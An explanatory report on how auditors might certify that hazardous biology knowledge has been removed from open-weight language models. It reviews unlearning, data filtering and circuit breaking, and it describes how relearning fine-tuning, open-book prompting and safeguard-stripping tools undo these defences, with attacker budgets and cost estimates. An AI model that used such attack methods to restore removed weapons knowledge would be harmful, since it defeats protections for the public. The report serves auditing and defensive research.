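# Certifying knowledge removal in open-weight AI models when attackers can outspend the auditor

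## What it takes to certify that knowledge has been removed

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and its knowledge of chemistry or French verbs is stored somewhere among them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then copy the resulting open-weight model, run it on private hardware and retrain it. This retraining, known as fine-tuning, starts from the finished weights and continues on a smaller set of new examples. Firms use it to adapt a general model to their own documents, while other people use it to remove safeguards.

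Publishing a model's weights limits what the developer can do about dangerous knowledge in it. A company that serves a model from its own machines can screen questions, ban users and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Filters that a developer ships alongside the weights are little help, because the user can switch them off.

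Knowledge removal is any attempt to leave a model's weights without a body of knowledge, such as the parts of virology that would help someone build a weapon. The auditor who certifies the removal may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside firm. Before release, the auditor has to judge how well the removal will hold once strangers have the weights.

### Filtering, unlearning and relearning

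Developers can act before or after training. Before training, they can filter the data, removing documents on a topic so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology with a keyword list that flagged suspicious documents and, in one version, a small classifier that checked some of the flagged documents more closely. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The keyword list alone removed about one document in twelve, because the researchers preferred losing harmless text to missing harmful text. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after training may have to retrain the model from scratch.

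Unlearning is a cheaper method that uses further training to try to delete knowledge a model has already acquired. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described the ideal as a model that cannot show the unwanted behaviour even under knowledge-extraction attacks, in unfamiliar situations or after small amounts of fine-tuning. It added that unlearning methods often fall short of this.

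The design of a leading method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), suggests why, because it doesn't require the facts themselves to disappear. Each layer of a model turns text into a pattern of internal activity. RMU retrains the model to push the activity for text on the forbidden topic towards a fixed random direction, while a penalty discourages changes to the activity for ordinary text. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as flooding the model's internal signal with noise, which obscures the model's access to the knowledge.

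Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has become the usual harmless stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. Unlearning lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score on a broad academic exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took a copy of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had treated with the unlearning method RMU and retrained it on a few hundred questions from a pruned version of the benchmark. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy on questions that were not used in the retraining.

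A relearning attack fine-tunes a released model to restore knowledge that someone removed. The weakness persists in models newer than those of 2024. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained unlearned copies of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, by a modest fixed amount. The copy treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points, averaged over the biology and computer-security questions, and a copy treated with a refined version of RMU regained 30.

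### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

Deeb and Roger retrained on one set of questions and tested on another. Had they tested on the same facts, a recovered score would have shown only that a model can learn what it is taught. They used facts that nobody could work out from one another. For example, nobody could work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 from the dates of a hundred other events. So if a model retrained on other dates starts giving 1948, the answer must already have been in the weights.

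They define removal using Y, the true answer to such a question; θ, the weights after training; and U, the unlearning procedure. U has removed the information only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, meaning that the unlearned weights contain no information about which answer was true. Knowledge is absent if it meets this condition, and suppressed if it fails the condition but the model no longer produces it when asked.

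The tested methods mostly suppressed knowledge rather than removing it. For facts that models had learned in their original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the untouched original reached after the same retraining. A model that had never seen the facts being tested, a list of invented people and random birth years, peaked at 31.2% under the same procedure, not far above guessing. Retraining therefore did little unless the knowledge was already there. However, when a model was first taught the invented birth years by fine-tuning and then made to unlearn them, two of the three methods held recovery below 35%. Tests on newly inserted facts can therefore overstate how well a method removes older ones.

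*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines how erased knowledge returns in networks that learn logical clauses. Fine-tuning an "erased" network, even on unrelated clauses, moved the weights almost exactly back along the line that the erasure had taken. Large language models may not retrace the erasure so closely, but the result is consistent with how quickly they recover erased knowledge.

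A low score on the released model cannot show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, because either would lower the score. Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that a low-scoring model likely lacks the knowledge. In their tests, simple classifiers trained to read answers from the model's internal activity did barely better than chance, and an automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer failed after more than seven hours on one graphics processor. But neither test changed the weights. Li and colleagues mainly had in mind models behind a company's interface, whose users never hold the weights, so their evidence does not offer the same reassurance for an open-weight model, whose weights an attacker can change.

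Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that most of this work should not be called "unlearning". They define the term strictly as producing a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data in question, and they class WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. The strict standard is the right one for absence, but an auditor will seldom have the retrained model it requires, since few developers train a second large model just for comparison. Without that model, it is also hard to interpret how fast the knowledge returns. As Deeb and Roger point out, without a baseline nobody can tell whether recovery after a given amount of retraining means that the knowledge was hidden or that the model learned it afresh.

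A model can also score low because the removal method damaged it. Some of the methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested broke the model, reducing its accuracy to chance, and the broken models regained about one point or less under attack. On a chart of attack results, they look like the most secure models. An auditor has to check that a model still works before crediting it with resistance.

Even knowledge that is truly absent from a model can be supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a subject it was never trained on, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. For the auditor, then, suppressed and absent knowledge differ in how much effort it takes to restore them. Suppressed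 knowledge takes little, while absent knowledge takes as much as teaching the model the subject. A certificate can therefore describe tamper resistance, the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard by modifying the model.

### How far to trust WMDP-Bio

Nearly every figure in this field comes from WMDP-Bio or related tests, so their faults matter. WMDP-Bio's questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics closely related to it, because publishing the dangerous facts would itself be hazardous. This substitution seems reasonable, since models scored about the same on the public set as on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld as too sensitive to publish, both before and after unlearning. But the test measures recall of facts. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine those facts into a working plan, and the test does not measure laboratory skill.

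The multiple-choice format also gives away some answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, so an unlearned model that climbs from 29% to 46% after retraining may have recovered some virology or may have learned to prefer long answers. To reduce the problem, they cut the test to 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. They also built a second version that presents each answer separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it.

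This probably doesn't explain away the relearning results. One of Deeb and Roger's datasets contains questions about the years of twentieth-century events, and accuracy recovered there too, even though every option is the same length. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) gives examples of written answers to biology and computer-security questions. In many of them, the unlearned model produced nothing informative, while the retrained model received grades close to the original's from an automated judge. In others, retraining made no difference.

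### Why the attackers have the easier job

Deeb and Roger write the defender's problem as a minimum over a maximum: find the unlearning method for which the best possible attack recovers the least. An audit shows only how much the strongest attack the auditor ran could recover, which is a lower bound on what the best possible attack would recover. Raising that bound takes more attempts, and there are many to try, because one basic kind of fine-tuning attack can vary in its training data, length, algorithm and many finer settings. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and note that nobody yet knows which variations an auditor could safely skip.

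The auditor must also finish by the release date on a fixed budget, while attackers have no deadline and need to succeed only once. Suppose, for illustration, that any one team has a 1% chance of finding an attack that works. A single auditor will almost certainly miss it, but among 300 teams working independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 95%. Real attackers copy one another, so they try fewer distinct attacks than this calculation assumes. But copying also helps them, because anyone who succeeds can post the retrained weights for others to use without any skill. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The original weights also stay unchanged after release, so attackers can try any technique invented later.

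The auditor does have some advantages over an attacker. A cooperative developer can explain how the defence works and share the model as it was before unlearning, which shows how much knowledge there is to recover. An attacker who has only the released model has to guess at both.

### The four parts of an attack budget

"More resources" is too vague to audit against. An attack budget consists of compute, elapsed time, skill and data, and an auditor can have plenty of one but little of another.

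Compute is the easiest to count, usually in GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour). The heaviest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 GPU-hours. Casper and colleagues suggest that even attacks with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most auditors can afford any single attack of that size, but the total cost grows with the number of variations they try.

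Elapsed time is a separate constraint. With more processors, an auditor can finish each run sooner or do many runs at once. But when each result suggests what to try next, the attempts have to be made in order, so no amount of hardware can make a six-week audit equivalent to the two years a patient attacker might spend.

The attacker's skill affects how strong a defence appears, as the gap between tests by its builders and tests by other people shows. According to Casper and colleagues, builders often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In second-party tests, where other people attack the safeguard, they put the best result for defences added after training at around several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but defences clearly do worse in second-party tests. An auditor with a large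 cluster but no experienced attackers could overestimate a defence just as its builders did, and spend more money doing so.

The evidence is mixed on what data an attacker needs to recover removed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten material even when the new training data is harmless and does not contain it. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on ordinary encyclopaedia text was enough to undo one post-training defence. But in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the same sort of text left unlearned models well below their original scores. For some defences, then, an attacker needs documents on the subject itself, and a specialist may have better ones than the auditor can lawfully collect. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle finding training data is.

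An auditor could therefore match a criminal group's computing power but spend less time on the attack than the group would, or match a university team in everything except its private library. It is unclear whether auditors can match each of the resources of the attackers they are supposed to stand in for. Where they can't, they might only be able to issue a bounded certificate, which states that the removal withstood named kinds of attack up to a stated budget. It is also unclear how much a developer or a government could safely rely on such a certificate.

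## Choosing the attacker the certificate must cover

A bounded certificate has to state an attack budget, so the auditor must decide whose budget to use. If it is too low, the certificate leaves out likely attackers. If it is too high, every model fails, because enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard. The auditor needs the budget of the worst plausible attacker, meaning the best-resourced one who could attack the model and has a reason to.

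### A scale designed for theft

An auditor could start from a scale of attackers drawn up by RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND (2024) designed it to help AI companies protect unreleased weights from theft, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reused it for the theft of research ideas. Its five levels, called operational capacities, describe the resources behind a single operation. The first is one person with limited security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable professional working alone for several weeks with up to $10,000. The third, which includes criminal hacking groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations, is ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. The fourth is a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people, a year and up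 to $10 million. The fifth covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as their highest priority, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND left published models out of its study because guarding particular copies of something anyone can download has no value. Applying the scale to them changes what the levels mean. Much of an intelligence agency's advantage over a criminal group comes from being better able to reach protected weights, since it can intercept communications, recruit insiders and rely on legal cover. None of this helps with weights that are already public. Skill at training models, knowledge of the subject, computing power and data still matter, and a private company may have as much training skill and computing power as many governments.

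Failure is also less of a setback when the weights are public. A thief who trips an alarm may lose the chance to try again, but someone fine-tuning a downloaded model on private hardware can fail a hundred times unnoticed. RAND's ratings estimate whether a single operation will succeed, while the number of attempts on published weights has no obvious limit.

RAND warns that one more attack costs a state far less than developing the ability to attack, since the state already has the staff and equipment. The same is true of a company with its own cluster of processors. When setting an attacker's budget, an auditor should therefore count the computing the attacker can use, including what it already owns, and not just the money it would spend.

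The original scale still applies directly only to stealing the version of a model that existed before unlearning. The developer usually still has that version, and a thief who steals it has no need to attack the released one. Data filtering leaves no such copy unless the developer also trained an unfiltered model for comparison.

### OpenAI's attacker for gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it defined an attacker for published weights in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). This attacker has technical expertise, can collect training data on the dangerous subject, and has a strong system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The attacker can also spend heavily on computing, for example a seven-figure sum in US dollars on GPU-hours, but lacks both the expertise and the compute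 to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

Seven figures means between $1 million and $10 million, which is more than the amount RAND assigns to a criminal group and at most the amount it assigns to a standard intelligence operation. The definition covers compute, skill and data, but it doesn't limit elapsed time, which is the remaining part of an attack budget.

The table adapts RAND's scale to published weights. The headcounts, times and budgets come from RAND, except the well-funded team's budget, which is that of OpenAI's attacker. The descriptions of skill and data are illustrative.

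| Attacker | Money | Staff and skill | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Up to $1,000 | One person who can run other people's tools | Several days | Public datasets |
| Lone professional | Up to $10,000 | One person who regularly fine-tunes models | Several weeks | Public papers and textbooks |
| Well-funded team | $1 million to $10 million | About ten specialists in training models, with advice from subject experts | Several months | Examples written for the purpose |
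| State programme | Up to $10 million for a standard operation, $1 billion for a top priority | 100 to 1,000 people, including weapons scientists | A year or more | Unpublished laboratory records |

The skill entries will go out of date first. RAND's studies of hacking suggest how quickly this can happen. An earlier one found that AI help gave people no statistically significant advantage at hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available by April 2026 made such skills much more accessible, even to people without special expertise. Fine-tuning a model is a different task, but it also consists mostly of writing code and reading results. If agents learn to do it well, a hobbyist's row will start to look like a professional's, and an auditor who fixes the skill level on release day will have underestimated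 later attackers.

OpenAI's definition also leaves out actors with more resources. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's plan for testing gpt-oss and asked what OpenAI assumed about the compute, expertise and data of attackers with few resources. OpenAI answered with the definition above. METR noted in its published review that nobody had asked it to judge the risk from actors with more resources than that, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining on the model and then releases the weights for others to build on.

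A search for malicious groups alone would miss the start-up, which may only want a better tool for designing vaccines. But it might have the specialist data that a criminal group lacks and more money than OpenAI's attacker, and it has a commercial or scientific reason to publish.

### One publisher can supply everyone

The hobbyist's row in the table is also misleading because a hobbyist who cannot restore removed knowledge can still download a model in which someone else has restored it. The relevant skill level is therefore the higher of the user's own and that of the most skilled group willing to publish a restored model.

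People already share modified models on a large scale, mainly on Hugging Face, which had about 2.67 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026 (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories there associated with the removal of safeguards. Only 3,471 of these held original modified models, and the others included compressed copies and merged models. The paper also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models, so a user may not have to handle the weights.

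Earlier counts were somewhat lower. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, which answer requests that the usual safeguards would block. These totals are a poor measure of growth because different search methods may explain much of the difference between them. Counting a single type of modified model is a better measure. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 models of one such type on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

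*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model for these models, though one popular model alone had 20 million. The creator of a free tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026). He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

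All of these figures concern models that no longer refuse requests. Removing refusals is much easier than restoring knowledge, because the information is still in the weights. The counts therefore show that many people will publish modified weights and many others will download them, but not that anyone has published a model with restored knowledge of weapons. There may also be less demand for such a model, since people want models without refusals for many harmless reasons, such as writing fiction, while few hobbyists need advanced virology.

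The best-resourced attackers may also be the least willing to publish. By publishing, a state programme would give away its advantage and a criminal group would attract attention. Academic teams and companies are more willing, because their reputations and sometimes their income depend on releasing their work. For an auditor worried about unskilled users, the relevant publisher is probably a good university group or a well-funded firm. Either has far more resources than the hobbyist, and roughly as many as the well-funded team in the table.

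### The cap set by cheaper routes

One argument for testing less than this is that a rational attacker will pay no more to restore knowledge than the cheapest other way of getting the same help would cost. The attack budget B then satisfies B ≤ min(M, T, P), where M is the cost of obtaining a comparable model without the removal, T is the cost of training a new model that has the knowledge, and P is the cost of supplying the knowledge in the prompt. If any of these costs is low, the auditor can ignore expensive attacks, because no rational attacker would run them.

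A comparable model without the removal costs an attacker almost nothing if somebody has already published one. OpenAI gave weight to the availability of such models when deciding whether to release gpt-oss, which it had trained on data with some of the biology removed. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of their biology tests, at least one of the three already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. After OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, it generally scored higher than the other three. But OpenAI had not fine-tuned those models in the same way, so the comparison understated what an attacker could do with them.

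An auditor who takes this route depends on other developers' choices. A single careless release permanently lowers the cap for every model of similar ability. The argument also becomes dangerous if every developer uses it. Each could cite the others' models as a reason to leave the knowledge in its own, and each could release a model slightly more capable than the last while truthfully calling the added risk small.

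Training a small model from scratch takes more compute, but the amount is finite. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations here. If a modern processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. The heaviest attacks on these models took 34 GPU-hours, so an attacker could use several hundred times as much compute before training from scratch took less. The new model would also have limited knowledge, since the unfiltered version scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio at the end of training.

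Most attackers cannot afford to build a large model themselves. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Matching these older models has since become cheaper, but the figures show how much more it costs to build a leading model than to fine-tune one. OpenAI's definition of its attacker excludes building a model.

### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

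The cheapest attack may be to leave the weights alone and give the model the missing information to read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. They had another AI model write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the summary but trivial with it. The tested model saw only the question in the "closed-book" version and also saw the summary in the "open-book" version.

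The filtered models answered well when they could read the answer in the summary. Circuit breaking was a better defence in this open-book test. It trains the model to scramble its internal activity on text about the forbidden topic, and models trained this way resisted answering even when given the summary. But fine-tuning removed this protection. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

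If a model could use knowledge from a document as well as knowledge it had learned in training, P would be close to zero and the auditor would not need to test beyond it. But the removal would also protect very little, because anyone could put the knowledge back by pasting in a document. The same is true of the other two routes. A low cap makes the audit easier only to the extent that it makes the removal less valuable, so a developer who cites one to justify a small set of tests is also conceding that the removal does little to stop a determined attacker.

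P is probably well above zero for the most dangerous tasks. The open-book questions were designed to be easy for anyone holding the right summary, so they tested whether a model could find an answer in a short passage, not whether it could plan a project that draws on fifty papers or notice that a published method leaves out a step. O'Brien and colleagues add that an attacker whose search tool can find the right document could read it without the model, which limits how much extra help the model gives.

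A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at searching for it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their field on the web, and expect the same may be true of language models. To their knowledge, nobody has directly compared large models with and without knowledge of a subject when both use search tools on complex real-world tasks. Until someone does, an auditor has little basis for treating information in the prompt as a full substitute for restored knowledge.

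### Where the cap fails

The cap is weakest for the most capable models, which matter most. Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology and then publishes it, and the model is far more capable than any other open-weight model. An attacker would want the reasoning of the developer's model combined with the missing knowledge. An older model may know more virology but reason less well, and a small new model would be worse still. The attacker might therefore be willing to pay up to the cost of training a model equal to the developer's, which could be far more than $10 million.

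This situation may not last. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six to twelve months. If a developer released an open-weight model as capable as the leading closed ones, rival open-weight models would need about that long to catch up, and an attacker willing to wait could then use one of those. The auditor would have to cover expensive attacks during the first year but could worry less about them afterwards, unless the rivals had removed the same knowledge, which would keep the cap high.

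The argument also assumes that the attacker is looking for the cheapest way to cause harm. But the biology start-up compares the cost of retraining with the revenue it expects from a better product, so the price of another route to a weapon doesn't affect its budget. Hobbyists who modify each new release within hours don't appear to be minimising costs either. When either of them publishes the modified model, the people who download it pay nothing, so the cap on the downloaders' budgets is irrelevant.

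### Settling on an attacker

These arguments rule out some of the candidates in the table. Certifying a model against a top-priority state operation with $1 billion has little point, because the operation could train a comparable model of its own. The hobbyist and the lone professional need no separate test, because a test that covers the most capable attacker likely to publish its work also covers the people who download that work. That leaves the well-funded team, defined to include honest companies with specialist data.

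The standard state operation is harder to dismiss. Its $10 million budget would not have covered the reported cost of training GPT-4, so the removal would be a real obstacle to it. But it has about 100 people, a year to work and perhaps unpublished laboratory records, so it exceeds OpenAI's definition in staff and possibly in data. An auditor could argue that a country with its own weapons scientists gains little from a language model. That is plausible for a major power but less so for a government starting a programme with few experts, which may be the kind of state that would benefit most.

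Even a well-funded team may be too small an attacker to certify against, because fine-tuning can start from any published weights, including those in which someone else has already restored part of the removed knowledge. A university group might recover some of the knowledge and release its version, a start-up might train that version further on its own data, and hobbyists might then combine the results. No participant would exceed the budget in the certificate, but their combined effort could, and it would have no deadline.

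## What a relearning attack costs

OpenAI assumes an attacker who can spend a seven-figure sum on GPU-hours. That would pay for training a small model from scratch many times over, but on a very large model it might cover only one thorough search for an attack that works. An auditor can tell which case applies by estimating what the attack would cost, and a first estimate takes a few lines of arithmetic.

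### From tokens to dollars

Training takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. This rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The formula also applies to fine-tuning, which takes less compute than the original training because D is much smaller.

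The next step is to divide by the speed of the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a processor that many data centres rent out, can reach about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of the peak. If F is the peak speed, u the share of it achieved and r the rent per GPU-hour, then

cost = 6PD × r / (3,600 × F × u).

The hourly rent for an H100 is the least settled of these numbers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate in mid-October 2026 at $3.53, while renters were paying smaller cloud companies $2.74. On 28 November the price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An index that combines prices from large and small providers, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract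 Composite Index methodology*, showed $2.82. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity booked and paid for in advance (IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated October 2026). The calculations that follow use $2.80, which is close to what most renters seem to pay.

GPU rents also rose during 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that short-notice capacity was sold out. In November, Nvidia's finance chief said that some customers renewing rentals of Hopper processors, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). An auditor who sets a dollar budget a year ahead may therefore be able to run fewer attacks than planned.

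### The attacks in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for longer than any earlier work they knew of, so *Deep Ignorance* is a good case for estimating the cost of an attack. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more science and more examples of instructions. One model trained on unfiltered data. Another trained on data from the strong filter, which used only the keyword list and dropped every document containing at least two of its 6,178 terms. A third used the same filter for the web text, but its last stage restored flagged documents that the classifier had classified as harmless. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

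Before any attack, the unfiltered model scored 43% on the 868 biology questions that are hard to guess from the options alone, and the two filtered models scored 35% and 34%. On the version of the test that presents each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored 24% and 27%, about what guessing would give. Filtering did little harm to general knowledge and reasoning, where the average score over four tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weaker one.

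The researchers then retrained the models on 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected while building WMDP. They ran four such attacks on each model, each lasting 10,000 steps (weight updates) and covering about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, either alone or with extra training against simulated interference with the model's internal activity.

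The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the models with only the later defences. They also kept their low biology scores after the training on encyclopaedia text that undid circuit breaking. Filtering did worse against one attack, which alters the model's internal activity while it answers but leaves the weights unchanged. It worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the test presented each answer separately, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the model to pick likely options and recovered little biology knowledge. These are the original results from 2025, before other researchers re-tested the models in 2026.

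The published curves show the average of the four attacks on each model. An attacker would keep the best of the four, so the average makes the defence look somewhat stronger than it was. O'Brien and colleagues also think other attacks would probably recover more.

Steps are also an awkward unit for comparing attacks, because one step may process a single example or more than a hundred. *Deep Ignorance* lists ten earlier papers that tried to extract dangerous biology by fine-tuning. The longest attack in each ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps, and in half of the papers it ran for fewer than 400. Multiplying each paper's highest step count by its highest number of examples per step gives at most 64,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 160,000 for *Deep Ignorance*. By this calculation, the new attacks were about two and a half times as large as the largest earlier ones, a smaller difference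 than the step counts suggest. This doesn't affect the comparison between filtering and circuit breaking, since both were tested against the same attack.

The table lists estimated costs for these attacks and some larger jobs, assuming GPUs run at 40% of peak speed and cost $2.80 per GPU-hour. All the costs are calculated from the formula rather than measured in actual runs.

| Job | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
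|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300-step attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 9 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.26 | $0.73 |
| 10,000-step attack on the same model | 300 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.7 | $24 |
| The same data used on a model the size of Mistral Large 4 | 300 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ | 62 | $173 |
| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | $45,000 |
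| Training a model the size of Mistral Large 4 from scratch | 20 trillion (assumed) | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 million | $11.6 million |

Attacks undid earlier safeguards within several hundred training steps, at a cost of about a dollar in computing each. Filtering withstood an attack that cost at least $24. The relative improvement is large, but the difference would deter hardly anyone who wanted the knowledge.

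### How the formula compares with real runs

O'Brien and colleagues also recorded that each of their heaviest attacks took 34 GPU-hours on H200 processors, about four times the formula's figure. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, which implies that the attacks ran at about 10% of peak. Each would cost $95 at the H100 rent, or $234 at the $6.88 an hour that EconoTimes gives for an H200. The higher figure is almost ten times the first estimate.

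One full run of the original training took 15,632 GPU-hours, within 3% of the formula's estimate of 16,000 in the table, but only because two errors cancelled. The training used 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of the six the formula assumes, mainly because the software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them. But the training also ran at 56% of peak speed instead of the assumed 40%.

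The training job probably ran more efficiently than the attack because optimizing it saved more money. Training a model used 128 processors for about five days, so efficient code saved thousands of dollars. Making an attack on two processors four times faster would have saved about $70. Attackers with small models can afford to run inefficient code, so an auditor who uses the formula to estimate what their attacks cost will usually guess too low.

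### Whether 10,000 steps is enough

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run more. Another thousand steps on their models would cost $2.40 by the formula, or just under $10 at the speed they achieved.

A million dollars would buy about 357,000 GPU-hours, enough for some 41,000 attacks of this size by the formula, or 10,500 at the measured speed. But training the same model from scratch, with the biology left in, would cost only about $45,000. No sensible attacker would spend a million dollars restoring the knowledge instead, so an auditor can leave out seven-figure attacks for a model this small.

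Training data may cost more than computing, however. O'Brien and colleagues expect high-quality data to become the bottleneck. They note that Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, and they suggest that collecting material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. On these figures, the data could cost thousands of times as much as the computing for one run.

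The $200,000 is a rough guide at best. It also paid for thousands of questions that an attacker would not need, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so someone content with published papers might assemble a similar collection for much less. Dangerous material could cost far more, because few people have the expertise to write or recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how the effort put into such a dataset affects the strength of the resulting attack. An auditor can therefore say what a given dataset would cost, but not how much of an obstacle that cost would be.

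Wallace and colleagues had better data than most attackers could assemble. When they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology, they combined public datasets with private ones from inside OpenAI, including one made with a biosecurity firm, and with examples that another AI model helped write. They note that some of this probably took more expertise than a novice has. The cost of the attack is hard to estimate because OpenAI did not publish the number of examples or steps, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. An auditor can therefore use the outcome of this attack, the best-resourced public one on an open-weight model, as a comparison, but can't use it to set a budget.

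### A model with a trillion parameters

The models that most need an audit are far larger. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, but only about 49 billion are active at a time because each token passes through only a few of the model's many separate blocks, called experts. The number of operations depends on the active parameters, so P in the formula is 49 billion. Repeating the *Deep Ignorance* attack with the same 300 million tokens would take 62 GPU-hours and cost $173. That is about seven times the cost for the small model, although Mistral Large 4 has about 150 times as many parameters.

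That price doesn't account for memory. The inactive experts still have to be stored, and at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.1 terabytes, or at least 27 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Retraining every weight takes more memory, because the software also has to track how each one is changing. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16.8 terabytes, which would fill 210 H100s. Since providers usually rent them in servers of eight, the attacker would need at least 27 servers, or 216 H100s. These would cost about $605 an hour at $2.80 each, or about $1,290 at Amazon's price. A hobbyist could pay for 62 GPU-hours but could not easily rent 216 H100s at once, especially when capacity is scarce.

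An attacker can reduce the memory needed by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of added ones, so the processors hold little more than the model itself. Two of the four attacks on each *Deep Ignorance* model worked this way, and the other two retrained all the weights. The published averages combine the two kinds, so they do not show whether training only added weights works as well for teaching a model a subject it never learned.

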